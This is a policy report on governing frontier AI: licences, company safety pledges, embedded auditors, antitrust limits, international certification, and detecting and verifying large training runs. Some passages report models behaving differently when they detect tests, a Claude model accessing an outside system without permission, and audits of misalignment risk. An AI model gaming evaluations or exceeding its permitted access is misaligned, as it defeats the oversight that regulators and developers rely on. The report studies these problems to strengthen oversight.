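| Test | The regulator or an approved tester looks for dangerous abilities | The company will use this same model, and the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Permission | The regulator allows the training or release, perhaps with conditions | The company keeps the conditions when nobody is watching |
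| Withdrawal | The regulator orders the company to stop using the model | The company reports accidents and shuts down every copy |

A company applying for a licence can cheat even during the test, as Volkswagen did. By 2015 it had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI company could deliberately build a model that behaves differently when tested. A model might also do this without the company's knowledge, since some models already change their behaviour when they detect a test.

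A regulator deciding on a training licence also has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using its predecessor and the developer's plan. A release licence lets the regulator test the real model, but by then the company may have used it internally for months, perhaps to build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that under Amodei's November plan, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either. Withdrawing a released model is easy if it runs only on the company's own servers, but nearly useless once people have downloaded it.

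Anthropic had already proposed something close to a licence in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside testers would check the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency could block a model or pull it from the market. Amodei compares this to the inspection of new aircraft, but the comparison makes AI testing sound more mature than it is, because no test of whether a model will obey is as reliable as loading a wing until it breaks.

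### Pledges that companies can rewrite

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to put stronger safeguards around more dangerous models, and other companies later published their own versions. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, without defining level 4 in the promised detail. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a later revision.

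The third version went further and dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The revision doesn't prove bad faith, since anyone who wrote rules in 2023 for models that nobody had built would have needed to revise them. But a competitor can't easily tell whether a company changed its rules for good reason or for convenience.

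Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists safety measures that were expensive for the company. For example, Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks this probably used up much of a several-month lead. The delay is a costly signal that can reassure a partner in a stag hunt, and it is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the policy document.

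Good practice can also spread without laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to job candidates, but it is less likely to persuade a company to delay its main product.

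A company that delays training can lose much of its lead when the competition is close. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei presents such measures as experiments and says that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

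### Why competitors can't just sign a contract

A company that fears falling behind might still hold back if its competitors did. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes a market-leading AI company that expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". American law makes it dangerous for companies to agree to this by contract, which would be the obvious next step.

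The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A joint pause on new models looks a lot like such a deal. Safety is not a reliable defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, saying price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An industry that believes competition is harmful has to ask Congress for an exemption.

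Companies could more easily defend joint safety testing or warnings about a dangerous flaw under antitrust law. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme for pausing when a model fails a safety test. If each developer pauses by itself under public pressure, prosecutors have no obvious agreement to challenge. If developers agree to pause together, or accept a common auditor whose finding stops all of them, prosecutors do have an agreement to challenge. If a statute requires the pause, the companies are obeying the law.

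The suspicion behind antitrust law is reasonable when a handful of AI companies agree to slow down. They would also save billions of dollars on chips, and their customers couldn't tell whether they had agreed for safety or for profit.

### Letting the auditors in

A company can make its pledge more credible, without a deal with competitors, by letting outsiders check it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to do this, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

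The White House adopted part of the idea on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "super intelligence" safety accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

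On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that they choose their own reviewers.

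Anthropic cites bank supervision as a precedent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that regulators put examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an authority that can order it to change. Banks also get many more examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says six people can't audit a frontier lab.

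Even examiners with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them.

### What METR could confirm

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before its staff moved into the company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

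Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

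A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but not what the company itself has missed. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about another risk. In August, assembling transcripts for METR's audit led Anthropic to find a set that its own search had overlooked. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth case of a Claude model getting into a real outside system without permission. The company then widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no others as serious.

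METR had more access for its November review, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so everyone else has to trust METR.

METR in turn has to trust Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received non-public material but still had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it didn't expect its methods to withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. Embedding evaluators therefore relies on the company's good faith, with some monitoring added. It suits a company that wants to find its own mistakes, and might catch a careless company, but a company could fairly easily hide a separate project from six evaluators.

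### Powers that governments already have

The United States already uses export controls as a kind of licence. A firm that wants to ship advanced chips to a restricted country needs a permit from the Commerce Department and has to say who will use them. The department can limit which models developers there train by refusing permits. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the permit requirement to some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. However, an export permit depends mostly on who the customer is, and it isn't evidence that a model is safe.

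Three major proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the closest to a release licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, so companies could no longer pick their own. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

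Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz writes that the bill would have overridden many state laws and was not clearly better than passing nothing. One critic thought it made blocking a model extremely hard for the government. Amodei conceded the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, he writes that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to demand more.

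The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't apply for permission beforehand, so it mostly acts after a company has built the model.

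China's 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment focuses heavily on political content, and the rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public in China, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without filing. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, covers a broader range of risks, and version 2.0 already warned about loss of human control. But the framework began as guidance, which doesn't require companies to get a permit.

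### Certifying countries instead of companies

Different national rules would let developers move to the most lenient country. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify whole jurisdictions. It would check that a country had adequate rules and a regulator able to enforce them, and that regulator would inspect the companies. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. This partly avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, because foreigners would examine the regulator and see much less of the companies.

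A scheme like this already works in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration rates whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could no longer add flights to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

Wagman takes her model from the Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group she once chaired. The G7 countries created the task force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from other countries study a member's laws, spend two or three weeks in the country questioning officials and banks, and publish their findings. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list". Banks everywhere then become wary of dealing with them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary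 Fund estimated in 2021 that a grey listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

For AI, Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a general speed limit. Her examples include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in the use of chips. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching that ability. Someone would have to judge when the signs justified this. Even with its deep access, METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Visiting experts from a rival state would probably have less access and more disagreements over what they found.

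Neither design works well when a great power declines to be judged. Mexico depended on American airports much more than the United States depended on Mexican airlines. A body that refused to certify the United States would ask its members to give up American chips, cloud services and many of the best models. If it refused to certify China, they would have to stop buying a large share of the world's manufactured goods, more and more of which rely on AI.

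The Financial Action Task Force has already faced this problem. In 2016 its evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force didn't put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to correct the failing, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but over the next two years its members didn't agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

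Certification could still be valuable for countries other than the United States and China. It would discourage them from becoming havens for developers trying to avoid licensing at home, and it would give the two powers a reason to accept standards that others already applied. But both powers would have to volunteer for assessment, and neither currently has a full licensing system to certify.

### Does licensing protect incumbents?

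Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, responded to Amodei's November essay with an old objection to licensing. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that licensing lets companies that can afford large legal teams write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had not considered how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

Anthropic's June proposal would exempt small firms. According to The Decoder, it would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most startups would be well below those limits, but the burden would be heaviest, relative to its budget, for a challenger that had just crossed them. For example, a hypothetical compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 5% of a $1 billion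 research budget but only 0.5% of a $10 billion one.

The exemption also leaves a safety gap. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A small company could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and remain exempt. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would cost under $2 million two years later. Anthropic suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do. That would close the gap by bringing in more small companies, which is what Le Pogam fears.

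Some rules burden the leading company most. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to a model much more capable than its predecessors, so the leader would lose time while the others caught up. A levy proportional to revenue could pay for the tests, so that a newcomer wouldn't face the same bill as Google. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would somewhat limit the regulator, although a company with a large legal team could also use these protections more easily to fight a refusal.

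## Can a state hide the chips and data centres for a large training run?

Licensing authorities and treaty inspectors can examine only the training runs they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: making declared data centres obey the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to declared data centres, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because it gets harder as a cheater needs less hardware.

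### The size of a secret run

If a state secretly trained a model with 10^26 operations, that would still be a large run. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, according to a December 2026 post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

At the chip speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 useful operations per second), the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the state would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit for comparing chips. They would draw about 32 MW and use 70 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days, roughly what 6,500 American homes use in a year.

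This is a tiny share of what either China or the United States has. IFP estimated in October 2026 that China could use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about a million of them through foreign cloud services, which leaves 3.6 million of its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States, which suggests the country had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025.

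| Secret run | Duration | H100s needed | Power | Share of China's own stock | Share of the US stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 90 days | 320 | 0.3 MW | 0.009% | 0.002% |
| 10^26 | 90 days | 32,000 | 32 MW | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | One year | 8,000 | 8 MW | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10^27 | 90 days | 320,000 | 320 MW | 9% | 2% |

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI similarly estimates that a run of 10^27 would take at least 200,000 chips. All these figures cover only the final run. A state that repeated a known training method might need little more, but one that wanted to go beyond the frontier would also have to run experiments. If the experiments took twice as much computation as the final run, a 90-day project that included both would need 96,000 chips for a final run of 10^26.

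### Searching for buildings

In an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined ten ways to find hidden AI projects. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellites, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and two use chips that report where they are or what they are doing. Larger studies in 2025 kept most of these methods but allowed for more determined cheating. Harack and colleagues assume that a state can spread a run over many sites with almost no loss of efficiency, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

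Satellite images work well for estimating the capacity of a large site that somebody has already found. Epoch AI did this for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, after Huawei announced it. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that analysts counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that the site's electrical power, 286 MW. The substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW) gave similar figures. The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so Epoch used Huawei's sales to infer that there were about 113,000 chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. On these figures, Huawei's chips need roughly three times as much power as H100s for the same work. A secret 90-day run on Huawei's chips would draw nearly 100 MW, which would make it easier to spot than the same run on H100s.

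Finding an unknown site means picking it out from ordinary buildings. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times as large have a cooling tower. A thousand chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on many other buildings, and a hundred fit into a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. Infrared cameras can help because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, but factories give off heat too.

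Electricity records have the same weakness, and a foreign government needs either the power company's cooperation or spies to get them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Screening a million of these businesses with a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would give inspectors 10,000 false alarms to check.

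Changes in construction could make data centres harder to detect from grid data and satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site in Inner Mongolia whose own wind farms should supply over 60% of the electricity for its first two phases. Its cooling system needs no conventional central chillers. A campus of that size would still be easy to find, but a 10 MW site built the same way would leave fainter traces than a conventional site of the same size. The developer also built the first 120 MW in less than a year, so a map of data centres soon goes out of date.

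Satellites could therefore detect the 90-day run at 10^26 if the state made no effort to hide it, while the one-year version would fall just below the 10 MW that they reliably detect. If the state did try to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. Their 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

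### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret buildings. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity a treaty restricts, and they come from very few places. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Inspectors at the plants could register every chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Other inspectors could count the chips there and install cameras to make sure they stayed.

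Newer chips could also report their own location. Several servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip can delay its reply, but the signal can't travel faster than light. The method reveals only a general location, so it is less intrusive than a visit. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another device to reply from somewhere else. Most existing chips would also need extra hardware.

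Only a few companies handle the chips before they leave the packaging plant. The chips then pass through server makers, cloud companies and resellers, where smugglers have obtained them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 20 times what the 90-day run needs.

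Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted the doubtful ones and allowed for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each seemed to sell. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the first method depends heavily on a guess that the known cases are a quarter of the total. Epoch based this guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

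Company records and customs data have exposed discrepancies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own count at the company's sites came to about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the rest went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison was possible because selling such chips is legal in China, so Chinese customs had little reason to hide the imports, but a government that was breaking a treaty could falsify its figures.

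Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to how a state would cheat on a treaty. The United States has had no complete register of chips, and Fortune (2026) describes a growing number of prosecutions under a system that relies heavily on companies' own compliance programmes. A register and regular counts would probably have exposed the large diversions sooner. But the smugglers were mostly private traders, whereas a state violating a treaty would have the help of its own customs service and police.

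### Chips already sold

A register would have to begin with the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified from public sources hold only 15% of the total. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That million would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is 30 times the number needed for the 90-day run.

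Even a very good count would leave room for cheating. If China declared its 3.6 million H100-equivalents and auditors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 36,000, enough for the training run. Some of these would be broken, in warehouses or in transit, and a violator could claim that all of them were. Auditors would need to resolve discrepancies well below 1%, probably by checking serial numbers at the sites instead of comparing national totals.

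Foreign records also omit the chips that China makes itself. IFP expects China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power available in 2027, about 65% of it from American designs. The other 35% would be about 3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch, but Horinger alone already has more than twice what the 90-day run needs. A complete register would therefore require inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as at TSMC.

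A state could also rent chips abroad. IFP expects China's access to compute through foreign clouds to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The data centres may be well known, but the company renting out the chips may not know who the customer is or what the work is for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. A treaty would need such a rule in every country where companies rent out large clusters.

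### People who might talk

A secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, and any of them could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work such as recruiting agents and intercepting messages. All three have precedents and need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

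If each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance per year of telling a foreign government, a project with 500 such people has a 92% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 has a 22% chance. Real projects can stay secret for much longer than this suggests. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior insider described it to the West until 1989. Secret police can discourage people from talking, and managers can choose staff with the most to lose. As AI does more of the research, a project may also need fewer people.

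Financial rewards can make people more likely to report a hidden project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018 it awarded three whistleblowers a total of $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. A reward is little incentive to an engineer who can't contact the people offering it, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. Interviewers could ask where coworkers had moved to and look for inconsistencies in the answers.

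A tip is much more useful if inspectors can act on it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. These might work better for AI than for biological weapons, because ten thousand H100s are much harder to get rid of than a bacterial culture. They fill about 1,250 servers weighing some 130 kg each. If the owner removed them before the inspection, inspectors would still find an empty hall with 10 MW of power and cooling, although they couldn't prove what had been there.

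### How fast a threshold goes out of date

All these methods get weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The 90-day project would shrink from 32,000 chips to 5,400 and then to 900, which need less than 1 MW. After about eight months, it would already be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

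Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Together with gains in efficiency, this growth cuts the share of new chips that a cheater would have to divert about 15-fold each year. A chip register that was accurate enough when a treaty began could soon be too crude, unless the treaty also slowed chip production or research into efficiency.

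Some proposed caps on training compute are already out of date. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a firm cap: one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of 10^27 operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge the compute used to train publicly available models, they are unlikely to estimate a secret model's compute more accurately.

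The erosion of a compute cap by better algorithms matters less if a treaty is meant to preserve a balance between rivals. If both sides may train with up to 10^25 operations and one secretly uses 10^26, better algorithms help both, so the cheater still needs ten times as much computation as its rival to get the same relative advantage. But if the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a model above a certain level of danger, the cap has to fall sixfold a year to keep that level out of reach. The 10^24 draft has this second purpose, so it would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so the draft depends on chip tracking and whistleblowers.

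In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by their perplexity instead of the computation that goes into them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so a lower score means better predictions, however efficiently the developer achieved them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers this much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

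Kaplan replied that perplexity leaves out what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 score almost the same on OpenAI's measure, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either and scores 137 on the index. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests, resident auditors and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. These all require access to the model, so they could not help anyone find a secret one. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but chips and electricity are the only inputs a rival has much chance of detecting from outside.

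### Many sites and finished models

A cheater could also divide a run among several sites. The sites would normally have to exchange results constantly, but developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train separately for a while before combining the results. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a treaty might make this more common by driving such runs into hiding. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

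Splitting the run across many sites has drawbacks for the cheater. With 1,000 chips at each of 32 sites, no single building would stand out in satellite images. But if each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 81% chance of finding at least one. More sites also mean more staff and more deliveries. Even then, finding one site of 1,000 chips wouldn't prove that the other 31 existed, and the state could dismiss it as an oversight by a local company.

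Inference is even easier to spread out than training, because copies of a finished model can work without exchanging much data. Transformer cites an estimate that inference takes up 44% of OpenAI's compute, so a state could plausibly explain a large cluster running at full power as inference. With more chips for inference, a state can also use more computation on each answer and run more copies of a model to do AI research. Both could give the state an advantage, but a cap on training would not limit either.

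Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between training and inference, since the model has to attempt many tasks. The 10^24 draft therefore has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. At the chip speed used above, 32 H100s, which fit into four servers, would reach that limit in 90 days. Inspectors could enforce this limit at declared sites if they could tell what the chips were computing, but they would have almost no chance of finding four undeclared servers.

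## Can inspectors check what chips are computing without learning secrets?

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the servers and check their serial numbers, but this doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. These tools must show that the site followed a rule without exposing the host's models, data and customers. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify limits on data-centre computing in this way today, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort.

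### One claim at one site

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 operations, and a company has declared a site with 10,000 H100 chips. The company has to prove that no training run above the cap took place there. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the site can do about 3.1 × 10^25 useful operations in 90 days, so a forbidden run would take up about a third of that capacity. The company declares when the chips were idle and how it used them the rest of the time, for example to serve customers or for training runs below the cap.

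A cheating company has to explain that missing third. It could describe the forbidden training as customer service, report the chips as idle, or present one long run as two short ones. Inspectors therefore have to check both that the declared work happened and that nothing else ran on the same chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification system is only about as strong as the weaker of these checks, because a cheater will choose the one that is easier to evade.

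The paper proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, all of which could also expose hidden sites. Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance by itself, so the system would still work if one failed. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time.

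The methods differ in what they reveal and whom the two sides have to trust:

| Method | Evidence | What the rival receives | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Saved records of the work | Pass or fail | A jointly secured computing cluster |
| Power meters | The electricity a chip or building uses | Readings or an alarm | The meter and its calibration |
| Network gateway | Traffic in and out of the site | Short codes that don't reveal the traffic | That the site has no other links |
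| Connection limits | Cables and link speeds | The network's layout | Inspections of cables and switches |
| Attestation | Logs from inside the chips | Signed statements | The chips' designer and manufacturer |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Answers to agreed questions | That enough employees would tell the truth |

### Sealed records and random re-runs

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The company first has to commit to its records, so that it can't rewrite them after learning which parts the inspectors will check. It does this with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The procedure could work like this:

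1. During training, the company regularly saves the state of the model. It gives the inspectors a hash of each saved state and of the code and data, but keeps the files.
2. The inspectors later choose some segments of the run at random.
3. For each segment, the company loads the saved starting state, code and data into a secure cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the segment and compares the result with the next saved state.
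5. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

This also makes it hard to report one training run as two. The company would have to claim that the second half started from fresh random numbers, but rerunning the first segment of that half from those numbers wouldn't produce the partly trained model the company had saved.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) details the check for a single block of training. Protected hardware loads the block's parameters, rejects them if their hashes don't match, and repeats the calculations and the resulting updates. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) adapts the idea to older chips, which do the training while a trusted processor recomputes a sample of the steps and stops the run if it finds too large a discrepancy.

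Both sides have to trust the cluster that re-runs the computations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspectors provide and guard its chips, so that they know the test isn't rigged, while the host controls everything that leaves the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. In either case, the host would be sending its model into a building full of a rival's equipment, and would have to be sure that only the test's result leaves.

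Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original work, but a small sample is enough to detect large violations. If a fraction f of the declared work is false, one random check misses it with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of detecting a forbidden run over 90 days, if each check covers the same amount of computation:

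| Size of the forbidden run | Share of work, 10,000 chips | Checks | Share of work, 100,000 chips | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 32% | 8 | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10^24 | 3.2% | 92 | 0.32% | 931 |
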